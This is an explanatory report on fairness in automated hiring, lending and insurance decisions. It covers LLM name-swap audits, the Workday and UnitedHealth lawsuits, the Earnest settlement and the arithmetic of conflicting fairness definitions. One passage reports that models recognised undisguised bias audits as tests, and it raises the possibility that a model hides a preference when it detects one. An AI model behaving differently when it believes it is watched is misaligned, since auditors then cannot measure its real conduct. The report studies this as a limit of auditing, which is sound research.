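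In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the method to fourteen LLMs. They built four pairs of applicant profiles for each of 6,006 real entry-level US job postings, for a total of 24,024 pairs per model. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively White in the other. Each model saw one profile at a time and answered yes or no on whether to advance the applicant to a phone screen.

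Only pairs with different answers affect the result. For GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, only the White-named applicant got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named applicant did in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. In the other 94% of pairs, both applicants got the same answer.

None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by between 0.61 points for GPT-4o-mini and 3.01 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Two more showed small gaps in the same direction that were not significant after correcting for the number of models tested, and four showed no significant gap. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

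Gao and colleagues suggest that the change came from post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. They suggest that developers first overcorrected a bias in favour of White applicants and later came closer to neutrality. This remains a hypothesis because the researchers compared finished models, which also differed in size, training data and many other ways. A direct test would compare the same model before and after post-training.

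The evidence for a pattern over time is also weaker than it looks, because only one model represents 2023. That model accepted 91% of applicants, the highest rate of any model, so it did little screening. Release dates do not explain the differences among later models very well either. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B within a few months of each other, but the gap was 3.01 points for the first and a non-significant 0.16 points for the second.

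Castleman and colleagues provide some independent support for the direction of the newer gaps. When they forced models to choose between equal résumés, the models picked White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. They also suspect that attempts to remove bias went too far, but they did not test this explanation either. A preference for Black or female applicants is no more acceptable in a screening tool than a preference against them, because either way the model has used something irrelevant to the job.

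### A second audit finds no clear gap

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, got a different result with five more recent models. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent their models 40,726 requests to test whether the same reversal happens in hiring, lending and medical triage.

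The models rated each applicant from one to five, made a yes-or-no decision, and ranked applicants in groups of four. Three fields, three formats and four comparisons between groups made 36 planned tests. At the usual 5% level, about two would look significant by chance, so the researchers corrected for this, and none was statistically significant after the correction. Black-named applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher than White-named ones, which may be a small real preference. On yes-or-no decisions, the gap was 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero.

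An audit can also miss a disparity because it isn't sensitive enough. Vohra and Ravikiran checked for this by adding artificial disparities to the triage rankings. Their method estimated a large one almost exactly but could not reliably detect disparities as small as those in dispute. A bigger follow-up on hiring ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the charity study. For rankings in lending and triage, the data were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size.

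An applicant listed first in a group of four ranked 0.11 places higher than the same applicant listed elsewhere. This was about twice the largest effect of race or gender, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure that position mattered more. The researchers rotated the order so that position would not distort their results. A company that always lists applicants in the order they applied would give early applicants an advantage.

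Vohra and Ravikiran also looked for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In a separate session, they showed each model the request it had received earlier and asked what its purpose was. When the four applications were identical except for names associated with different races, the models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, and always when the question was multiple choice. The models also ranked the four applicants equal every time.

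The models also gave equal ranks when the four applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and they labelled those requests as fairness tests just as often. Equal ranks are the right answer for otherwise identical applications, so an undisguised ranking test can't show whether a model has a preference, including one it suppresses when it detects a test.

The researchers therefore relied on disguised rankings, in which the four applications differed in quality and each race appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position. When the models were asked an open question about these rankings, they mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time. With multiple-choice answers, the figure was 70%. But it was 74% for similar requests with no difference in race or gender, so the answer options probably prompted the suspicion.

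### Why the audits differ, and what neither one tests

The results conflict less than they first appear to, because the designs differ in several ways at once.

| | Gao and colleagues | Vohra and Ravikiran |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 14, from 2023 to 2026 | 5, all recent |
| Hiring applications | Profiles for 6,006 job postings | 12 base profiles, each under 40 names |
| Task | Yes or no | Rating, yes or no, and ranking |
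| Main results | One for each model | Averaged over the models |

Only one model, Qwen3.5-397B, appears in both studies. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black names by 1.04 points. A gap of that size in one model can disappear in an average over five, especially if another model has a gap in the opposite direction. A set of twelve profiles may also include few borderline applicants, the only ones for whom a name can change a yes-or-no answer. However, Gao and colleagues used one instruction and one format throughout, so the gaps they found might not appear with a different instruction or format.

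Small choices in an audit can also create a false gap between groups. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks on the wording of instructions, Black-named applicants seemed to do worse by 0.32 because Black and White names were on different applications in that part of the data. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01.

The results of both studies may not hold for the products employers use, because both tested general-purpose models with short instructions, mostly with extended reasoning switched off. A commercial product adds its own instructions, data, thresholds and settings, and Gao and Jiang's experiment shows that the procedure alone can change who advances. Names also give little indication of age or disability.

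Name-swap audits are also limited because they change only the name. Suppose a system rejects anyone with a gap in their employment history, and 10% of men and 25% of women have one. Out of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who are equally good at the job, 900 men and 750 women pass. A name-swap audit will find no difference, because a woman with a gap fails under a man's name too. Amazon's tool penalised words elsewhere in the résumé, so swapping names might have missed its bias as well. US law covers this kind of harm under disparate impact, the basis of the most important lawsuit over hiring software so far.

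### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and was rejected every time. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, some of the rejections came outside business hours and within an hour of his application, which he offers as a sign that software made the decision. The lawsuit now also alleges sex discrimination. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), citing Reuters, describes it as the first case to challenge the algorithms behind AI screening in general.

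Workday denies the allegations. It says that its technology considers only job qualifications, that it tests its products for bias, and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

Workday did not employ or refuse to employ anyone in the case, so an early question was whether federal discrimination law covered it. The law applies to employers, employment agencies and their agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. But she let the disparate impact claims continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Under that theory, a company that takes over part of employers' traditional role in hiring, such as rejecting applicants, can be liable for how it does the work. Lin reasoned that, on Mobley's account, the software did more than apply employers' criteria by rote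 and was "participating in the decision-making process". At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so she was deciding only what Mobley could try to prove.

In May 2025, the court conditionally certified a collective action on the age claim. This allowed people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 to receive notice of the lawsuit and join it. Workday objected that applicants had different qualifications and that employers used the software differently. The judge replied that the applicants shared one central question, whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantages people over 40. The standard for conditional certification is low, and Workday could ask the court to break up the group once both sides had gathered evidence. More than 15,000 people joined.

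In June 2026 the court denied most of Workday's request to dismiss parts of the amended complaint. The main result, according to lawyers in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, was that applicants who lived and applied outside California could proceed with claims under the state's employment discrimination law. The judge considered it enough for now that the plaintiffs allege Workday designed, trained and ran the screening tools from its California headquarters. The lawyers stress that this was not a ruling on the merits.

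The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability, arguing that individual lawsuits would be too expensive and complex (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). On November 10 Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the existing age group. Workday argues that the plaintiffs cannot show it used the tools on all of them in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*).

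The case against Workday depends largely on how much a tool's effect varies between employers. The plaintiffs say that Workday uses the same screening technology for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether it disadvantages a group. Workday replies, according to Bot Mutiny, that two different companies built the three features on different data and that each customer configures them. It also says that most of the people who joined the age claim have no evidence that any of the features ever scored them. The research gives Workday's argument some support, since the models' decisions changed with the procedure and the order of the list. But a tool can disadvantage older applicants at almost every employer even if the size of the disadvantage varies.

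Little public evidence bears directly on that question. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age. It also says applicants described the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak evidence, because most applications fail regardless of the employer. A useful test would compare the success rates of similar older and younger applicants with the feature on and off.

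The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its members can still sue individually. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

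## Can a credit model be fair in every sense at once?

Lenders usually have a clearer outcome to predict than hospitals or employers do. A borrower either repays as agreed or defaults, and the lender's records show which. A credit model can therefore predict something close to what the lender wants to know. But "treating groups alike" has several reasonable meanings, and when one group defaults more often than another, no realistic model can satisfy all of them.

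### From a probability to a loan

A credit model estimates the probability that an applicant will default. Suppose a lender offers one-year loans of $10,000. It borrows the money at 4%, charges 10%, and recovers half the principal when a borrower defaults. A repaid loan brings in $1,000 of interest and costs $400 in funding, for a profit of $600. After a default the lender gets back $5,000 but owes $10,400, a loss of $5,400. It breaks even at a default probability of 600 / (600 + 5,400), or 10%, so it approves only applicants whose estimated probability is below that.

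The lender could instead set each applicant's interest rate according to their risk. To break even, it would need to charge about 6.8% to someone with a 5% chance of defaulting, 10% to someone with a 10% chance, and 17.5% to someone with a 20% chance. It could also combine the two approaches, raising the rate with the risk up to some maximum and refusing anyone whose risk would require a higher rate.

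Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, give the general form of this rule. The decision-maker chooses the action with the highest expected benefit, given the predicted probability of each outcome. With two outcomes and two actions, this reduces to a threshold on the predicted probability. For simplicity, they assume that the decision does not affect the outcome, which is doubtful for loan prices. A higher interest rate makes a loan harder to repay, so charging a borrower more because of a predicted default may help cause that default.

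### Three definitions of fairness

Under equal approval rates, also called statistical or demographic parity, the lender approves the same share of applicants in each group. This protects a group's access to credit, which matters most when past exclusion makes its members look risky. But the definition ignores who would repay, so a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully among applicants in one group and at random in the other.

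A credit model can make two kinds of mistake. In a false alarm, it predicts default for someone who would have repaid, so the lender refuses the loan. In a miss, an applicant gets the loan and then defaults. Error rates are equal if creditworthy people face the same chance of a false alarm whatever their group, and if the model misses the same share of future defaulters in each group. Equal false alarm rates protect creditworthy applicants, while equal miss rates matter more to the lender. The lender bears most of the loss from a default, although the borrower is hurt too.

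The health algorithm was roughly calibrated for cost. A credit model is calibrated if the same score carries the same risk of default in each group. This protects the lender from mispricing its loans and borrowers from paying for risk they do not pose. If a score of 10% meant an 8% risk in one group and a 12% risk in another, members of the first group would be paying too much. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, add that a decision-maker who knew this would have a clear incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group.

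Calibration is fairly easy to satisfy. If a lender ignored everything except group membership and scored each applicant at their group's average default rate, its scores would be perfectly calibrated. Creditworthy people in the riskier group would have good reason to object, because their scores would overstate their risk.

### Why the definitions conflict

Researchers worked out how measures of fairness conflict during a dispute about COMPAS, a score that estimates the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that Black and White defendants with high-risk ratings reoffended at similar rates.

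Both claims were correct, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with records of 6,150 defendants. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. With rates that far apart, a score that satisfied Northpointe's test had to produce unequal errors. The same arithmetic applies to loans, and it needs four quantities for each group:

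- p is the base rate, the share of the group that would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who would default.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of future defaulters whom the model fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who would repay whom the model flags anyway. This is the false alarm rate.

In a group of N applicants, pN would default. The model flags a fraction (1 − FNR) of them, which gives pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags. Correct flags are a fraction PPV of all flags and wrong flags are the remaining 1 − PPV, so the number of wrong flags is the number of correct flags multiplied by (1 − PPV) / PPV. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who would repay gives the false alarm rate:

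FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false alarm rates must differ. This follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for every model and for human loan officers too.

Suppose that 10% of applicants in group A and 20% in group B would default, and that the lender refuses everyone its model flags. In both groups, half of the flagged applicants would default (PPV = 0.5), and the model misses 40% of the applicants who would default (FNR = 0.4).

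| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged, would default | 60 | 120 |
| Flagged, would repay | 60 | 120 |
| False alarm rate | 60 / 900 = 6.7% | 120 / 800 = 15% |
| Approval rate | 88% | 76% |

Flagged applicants are equally likely to default in both groups, and the model flags the same share of defaulters in each. Yet a creditworthy applicant in group B is more than twice as likely to be refused as one in group A.

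The lender can equalise the false alarm rates only by giving up equal miss rates or equal PPVs. If it keeps the PPV at 0.5 and lowers group B's false alarm rate to 6.7%, it will catch only about 53 of the group's 200 defaulters and miss 73% of them, compared with 40% in group A. If it still wants to catch 120 defaulters, it can wrongly flag only about 53 people. Then 69% of the flagged people in group B would default, compared with 50% in group A. The lender may not have good enough information about group B to flag people that accurately.

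Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result about the scores themselves, without any threshold. Their three conditions are that the scores must be calibrated within each group, that people who would default must have the same average score in both groups, and that the same must be true for people who would repay.

In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. If defaulters have an average score of y and repayers have an average score of x, then p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). For two groups with base rates of 10% and 20% to have the same x and y, x must equal both one ninth and one quarter of (1 − y). The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which means the model gives every future defaulter a score of 100% and everyone else zero.

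Perfect prediction is therefore one exception, but lenders cannot expect to achieve it, because they cannot predict from an application form every borrower who will lose a job or fall ill. The other exception is equal base rates. Giving everyone the same score then satisfies all three conditions but doesn't help the lender identify who will repay. A more useful score may satisfy them too.

### Is roughly fair good enough?

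A lender can respond to the impossibility result by accepting approximate equality, but this works well only when the groups have similar base rates. With base rates of 10% and 11%, and the PPV and FNR unchanged, the false alarm rates are 6.7% and 7.4%, a gap few people would consider serious. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, which says that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

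A lender can also accept smaller gaps between the groups on several measures instead of a large gap on one. In the example, it could flag 200 people in group B instead of 240, choosing those with the highest estimated risk. If 110 of them would default, the PPV is 0.55, the model misses 45% of defaulters, and the false alarm rate falls from 15% to 11.3%. Every measure now differs somewhat between the groups, but none differs as much as the false alarm rate did before. However, the lender has to use a different threshold for each group, which may be illegal.

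Another reply is that the definitions need not count equally, so a lender can justify putting one first. Kleinberg and colleagues call calibration clearly crucial for a risk tool, but they decline to recommend how to settle conflicts between definitions. Chouldechova thinks equal approval rates suit employment and university admissions but are hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. In lending, calibration matters most when the lender uses the score to set the price of a loan, because with an uncalibrated score one group pays for another's defaults. Equal false alarm rates matter more when the lender uses the score to decide whether someone can borrow at all.

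The law already sets some priorities. Sargeant and Magnusson criticise fairness research for treating unequal outcomes as the main sign of discrimination, and explain that UK law applies different tests. A lender that refused applicants for owning an Android phone instead of an iPhone might be penalising them for low income, but this would not be unlawful in itself, since income is not a protected characteristic. Direct discrimination based on a protected characteristic is unlawful even if the characteristic predicts risk. Insurers in the European Union could use sex to set premiums until 2012, when a court ruling ended the practice even though the statistical differences were real.

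UK law also prohibits indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact in US law, unless the practice is justified. Unequal approval rates can therefore lead to a legal challenge, but they don't prove that the lender broke the law. The lender has to explain why its practice is justified, and creditworthy applicants in group B may not accept accurate pricing as a good enough reason to refuse them twice as often.

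The impossibility results also take the base rates as given. Default rates depend partly on the price of the loan, as well as on wages, savings and family wealth. If group B defaults more often because lenders charge it more, lower prices would narrow the gap in base rates, which adjusting the threshold cannot do. A smaller gap would reduce the conflict between the definitions.

### Who gains from machine learning?

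Lenders have long used fairly simple statistical models that add up a limited number of facts about the applicant. Machine learning can find more complicated patterns, such as a debt that matters only for people with irregular income. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used US mortgage data to compare default predictions from the two kinds of model. It found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from a switch to machine learning. When the researchers modelled how lenders would set interest rates, machine learning widened the differences in rates both between groups and within them.

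This can happen even when the new model is more accurate and does not use race. In an invented example, the old model gives the same 10% risk of default to 900 borrowers, 600 from group A and 300 from group B. The new model distinguishes the 600 borrowers with steady incomes, who have a 6% risk, from the 300 with irregular incomes, who have an 18% risk. The average is still 10%.

In group A, 450 of the 600 people have steady incomes and get a better score, compared with only 150 of the 300 in group B. The average score becomes 9% in group A and 12% in group B. Under the old model, group A in effect paid for some of group B's risk, and under the new one it no longer does. The new model is fairer by the standard of calibration but worse by the standard of equal access to affordable credit.

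Fuster and colleagues distinguish two ways better technology can have unequal effects. One is flexibility, where the model finds a real relationship between the permitted facts and default, as in the example. The other is triangulation, where the model combines permitted facts to work out an excluded one, such as race. If irregular income predicted default only because it was more common in group B, the model would be using it to identify members of group B. Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the change in interest rates to flexibility.

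A rule against using race or close substitutes for it may limit triangulation, but it will do little about flexibility, since the pattern would be useful even if everyone belonged to the same group.

Like most research on default, the comparison is limited because only mortgages that lenders granted can default. The records therefore cannot show how rejected applicants would have fared under either model.

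### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 Earnest Operations, a student loan company, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending, in a case that concerned a fact about applicants' universities. The company had used algorithmic models since 2014 in a three-stage process for making personal and student loans, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025).

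One of the models used the Cohort Default Rate, the average default rate among borrowers from a particular educational institution. The state alleged that this led to unequal approval rates and loan terms for one product, with Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than White applicants. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) also lists a "Knockout Rule" that automatically refused applicants based on their immigration status.

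The two practices have different faults. The knockout rule was a fixed rule that anyone at the company could read. The Cohort Default Rate is a statistic that may well help predict default, because universities differ in the jobs their graduates get. But it assigns each applicant the record of other people who attended the same university, so a careful borrower looks riskier if she attended one with a high default rate. If Black and Hispanic students are more likely to attend such universities, creditworthy members of those groups will more often be wrongly rated as risky.

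A lender could defend the statistic on grounds of accuracy, while the state objected to its effect on approvals and prices. The case is a real example of the conflict between calibration and equal treatment. But the published account does not give default rates or error rates by group, so nobody outside the case can tell how much accuracy the statistic added or how large the disparity was. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

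The state also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, had trained them on arbitrary human decisions, and had sent rejected applicants inaccurate explanations for the refusal. Earnest agreed to stop using the Cohort Default Rate and the immigration rule, to adopt written policies on the use of AI, and to report regularly to the state.

FBT Gibbons' *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the settlement as the latest example of states acting after the federal government scaled back enforcement. A state can require changes from the lenders it investigates, but one settlement is little evidence of how common such models are.

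Evidence about LLMs in lending is even more limited. The banks that European supervisors examined reported no use of LLMs for credit scoring, and the name-swap audit by Vohra and Ravikiran did not test any lender's product.

### Lenders do not see the loans they refuse

Lenders can observe repayment only among people who received a loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which people have a label to learn from. A model trained on human decisions, as Earnest's models allegedly were, can have a label for every applicant, including those refused, but that label records a loan officer's opinion and doesn't directly measure repayment.

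Suppose a lender had 1,000 applicants last year and approved 700, of whom 70 (10%) defaulted. The default rate for all applicants would be 10.6% if the other 300 would have defaulted at a rate of 12%, and 19% if they would have defaulted at a rate of 40%. The lender's records would be the same in either case.

Some definitions of fairness are much harder to check than others. A lender can count approvals in each group and test whether its scores are calibrated among the people it approved. But it can't directly observe false alarms, where it refuses someone who would have repaid, and these are the errors that matter most to creditworthy applicants.

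The missing labels can mislead a new model as well. A loan officer may approve a few applicants with very low incomes because each has shown her a letter from a new employer. Most of them repay. If the letters are not in the data, the model associates very low incomes with repayment, and it may approve other low-income applicants who have no new job. Wrongly rejecting good borrowers is the opposite error, and it can last longer. If officers have always refused people from one district, the lender has no repayment records from that district with which to discover the mistake.

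Lenders can fill some of the gaps. They can check whether a refused applicant repaid a similar loan from a competitor, although the competitor may have offered different terms and probably had its own reasons for approving them. They can compare strict and lenient loan officers, much as Obermeyer proposed comparing hospital shifts that test more or fewer patients. Or they can approve a random sample of applicants who fall below the usual standard and see whether they repay.

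The random sample gives the cleanest evidence, but the lender loses money on it. In the first example, a loan to someone with a 20% chance of defaulting earns $600 four times out of five and loses $5,400 the fifth time, for an average loss of $600. Fifty such loans would cost the lender about $30,000. The experiment would also harm some borrowers, because about ten people who would otherwise have been refused a loan would default.

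### When more lending harms the borrowers

The harm to borrowers who default also complicates the case for equal approval rates. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models how a lender's decisions affect a group's credit scores. In the model, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score, defaulting lowers it, and being refused leaves it unchanged. A group benefits if its average score rises.

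Suppose that repayment adds 50 points and default takes away 150. A loan then helps a borrower on average if the probability of default is below 25%. Suppose also that a disadvantaged group of 500 applicants falls into five equal bands, with default probabilities of 5%, 15%, 40%, 50% and 60%. The lender approves the safest band first and then works down.

| Share of the group approved | Average change in score across the group |
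|---|---|
| 20% | +8 |
| 40% | +12 |
| 60% | +6 |
| 80% | −4 |

Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. It rises while the extra borrowers are likely enough to repay, then falls. A lender that breaks even at a 10% default probability will approve only the safest band, so the group gains 8 points. The group would gain more if the lender approved somewhat more borrowers.

A rule requiring equal approval rates can harm a disadvantaged group by making the lender approve too many of its members. Suppose the lender would approve 80% of a larger, better-off group, and the law requires the same rate for both. If the disadvantaged group is small, the lender will keep the common rate close to 80%, because refusing good customers in the large group would cost it more than making bad loans in the small one. The disadvantaged group's credit scores then fall by 4 points on average,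 whereas they would have risen by 8 without the rule.

Liu and colleagues also examined a rule that requires the lender to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group, which equalises the false alarm rate, one of the two error rates. In some cases this rule avoids harm that equal approval rates would cause, and in others the reverse is true. It can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. If that group has a few very safe borrowers and many risky ones, a profit-seeking lender may already approve a larger share of its creditworthy members than of the other group's, so equalising the shares can mean approving fewer people in the disadvantaged group.

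With different numbers, both fairness rules leave the disadvantaged group better off than profit-seeking does, so the results do not show that such rules usually do harm. The rules are also more likely to help if the lender underestimates the group's ability to repay, because it is then refusing people who would benefit from a loan. Because of selective labels, a lender could make that mistake for years without noticing. Liu and colleagues ran the model on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, and the outcomes were in line with their theory, but the data did not follow real borrowers through a change in lending rules.

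The reassuring result about profit-seeking lenders also depends on the assumption that a default costs the lender more, relative to the gain from repayment, than it costs the borrower. That is plausible for a bank that loses most of its principal, but less so for a lender that collects high fees or takes the borrower's car, because such a lender may profit from loans that leave borrowers worse off.

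A credit score is also a narrow measure of how someone is doing. A person who cannot borrow to repair a car may lose a job, but the model includes no harm from refusal. Liu and colleagues show how to add this effect. If refusal does enough harm, lending to riskier applicants could be worthwhile even if their average score fell.

They also propose a more direct rule, under which the lender would choose the approval rate that most improves the disadvantaged group's outcomes, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. In the example, it would approve 40% of the group if the limit allowed. This rule avoids using approval rates as a proxy for the group's welfare, but the lender has to know how a loan changes a borrower's prospects. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) offers a method for estimating such effects from records of what happened to people after an existing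 model's decisions. To use it, a lender would need information it has little commercial reason to collect, such as whether borrowers were able to save in the years after the loan.

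## Whose goals does an insurer's algorithm serve?

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older people. About half of its members belong to Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to provide the benefits. When one of these members needs nursing and therapy after a hospital stay, a good estimate of the recovery time helps both the patient and the insurer. If the estimate is wrong, the insurer may pay for a week of care the patient didn't need, or the patient may go home a week too early, unable to reach the toilet. Software that makes these estimates can therefore work well for the insurer and badly for its members.

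### How nH Predict estimates a stay

NaviHealth manages patients' care after they leave the hospital for several Medicare Advantage insurers, using a tool called nH Predict. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought the company in 2020. Much of what the public knows about the tool comes from a 2023 investigation by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news outlet. Their articles appear on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

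A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age, living situation and details such as how much help the patient needs with eating. The software finds similar people among the records of 6 million past patients and estimates how much therapy the new patient will need, how long the stay will last and when it should end. For a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease, it estimated a stay of 17 days.

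The estimate describes how long similar people stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Obermeyer, who led the study of the health-cost algorithm, told STAT that some patients leave a nursing home because they cannot pay or have poor insurance. Others can go home early because a relative can help.

Even if an insurer had a perfect record of how much care past patients needed, using the average as a limit would still deny care to patients who need more. Suppose ten similar patients needed 8, 10, 12, 13, 14, 15, 17, 20, 26 and 35 days of care. The average, 17 days, is sensible for planning when to order a wheelchair or arrange home visits. But if the insurer stops paying after 17 days, three of the ten patients lose a total of 30 days of necessary care.

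In 2019, an algorithm estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of treatment. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's conclusion "at best, speculative" and found that Security Health Plan owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

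### When the estimate becomes a target

According to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth's 2023 target for case managers was to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected, down from 3% in 2022. The company added up the days for all of a case manager's patients, so ten patients with a projected total of 100 days could stay a combined 101 days.

The target did not directly limit any one stay. The ten patients in the example would use exactly their projected 170 days even if nobody left early. But a single caseload is a small sample, and one case manager told STAT about a caseload of 27 patients. If those patients were like the ones in the example, chance alone would typically move their average stay about a day and a half away from 17 days, or roughly 9%. A case manager who let every patient stay exactly as long as necessary would exceed a 1% limit on such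 a caseload nearly half the time.

These chance differences would largely cancel out across the whole company, so it matters a lot how managers used the figure. A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the target was based on company-wide data, was one of several measures, and did not apply to individual patients. Former case managers said supervisors held them to it personally. One of them, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for missing several goals, including this one, and for filing documents late.

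The 2023 target also counted short stays, such as those of patients who soon returned to hospital. If naviHealth counted these at their actual length, a patient who got worse and left on day 4 of a projected 17 would improve the case manager's results, leaving 13 extra days for other patients.

UnitedHealth says its nH Predict tool is only a guide. The company's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who can approve care but cannot deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and, the company says, do not rely on the tool.

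The same memorandum says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to be in the nursing home, although they make the final choice of date. Payment stops only after a review, so the tool can affect when a doctor has the chance to end payment, even if the doctor never sees the estimate.

STAT's evidence suggests that some doctors did see the estimates. Records show that a naviHealth doctor cited the 16.6-day estimate when arguing that Walter no longer qualified. UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, and Walter had a different insurer, but former employees said the pressure to follow the estimates grew after the purchase. Several also said the tool was useful and that they objected to how managers applied it. The same formula can help a family prepare for a discharge or help an insurer enforce one, so nobody could tell from the software alone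 whose goals it served.

### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a post in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. His estate sued in November 2023. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), eight plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the algorithm nH Predict in place of doctors, knew that 90% of its results were wrong, and counted on few patients appealing.

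In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith to continue. UnitedHealth's policy documents say that clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions, and the two claims therefore depend on whether the company kept that promise. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that the judge distinguished the use of AI from the denial of benefits.

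The case against UnitedHealth may reveal little about whether patients needed more care, because the outcome could depend on whether software or doctors made the decisions, not on whether the denials were medically sound.

The next major ruling was about evidence. In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company also had to produce any projections of how much its purchase of naviHealth would save on this type of care, and records of how it evaluated and paid the staff involved. But the magistrate judge refused the plaintiffs' request for the source code, rules and data, so while they may learn a good deal about what UnitedHealth wanted from the tool, they will find it harder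 to check its accuracy. The judge did not rule on whether the tool decides coverage.

The order also cites an October 2024 report by Senate staff. Testimony to the North Dakota Legislature (2025) repeats the report's main figures. Between 2019 and 2022, UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital rose from 8.7% to 22.7%, and its denial rate for skilled nursing homes increased ninefold. The rise coincided with the introduction of nH Predict, but this is weak evidence that the tool caused it, because the tool arrived along with new staff and procedures when NaviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealth in July 2019. The report also concentrates on requests for approval before care begins, whereas an estimated length of stay matters most once the patient is in the nursing home.

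In September 2026 UnitedHealth responded to the allegations one by one in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). It denied the paragraphs alleging that nH Predict decides coverage, that the company disciplines staff who depart from the 1% target, and that appeals reverse over 90% of denials. Because UnitedHealth denied whole paragraphs, it is not always clear which part it disputes. For example, it denied the entire description of how nH Predict works, although it said in its own memorandum that the tool estimates length of stay from past experience.

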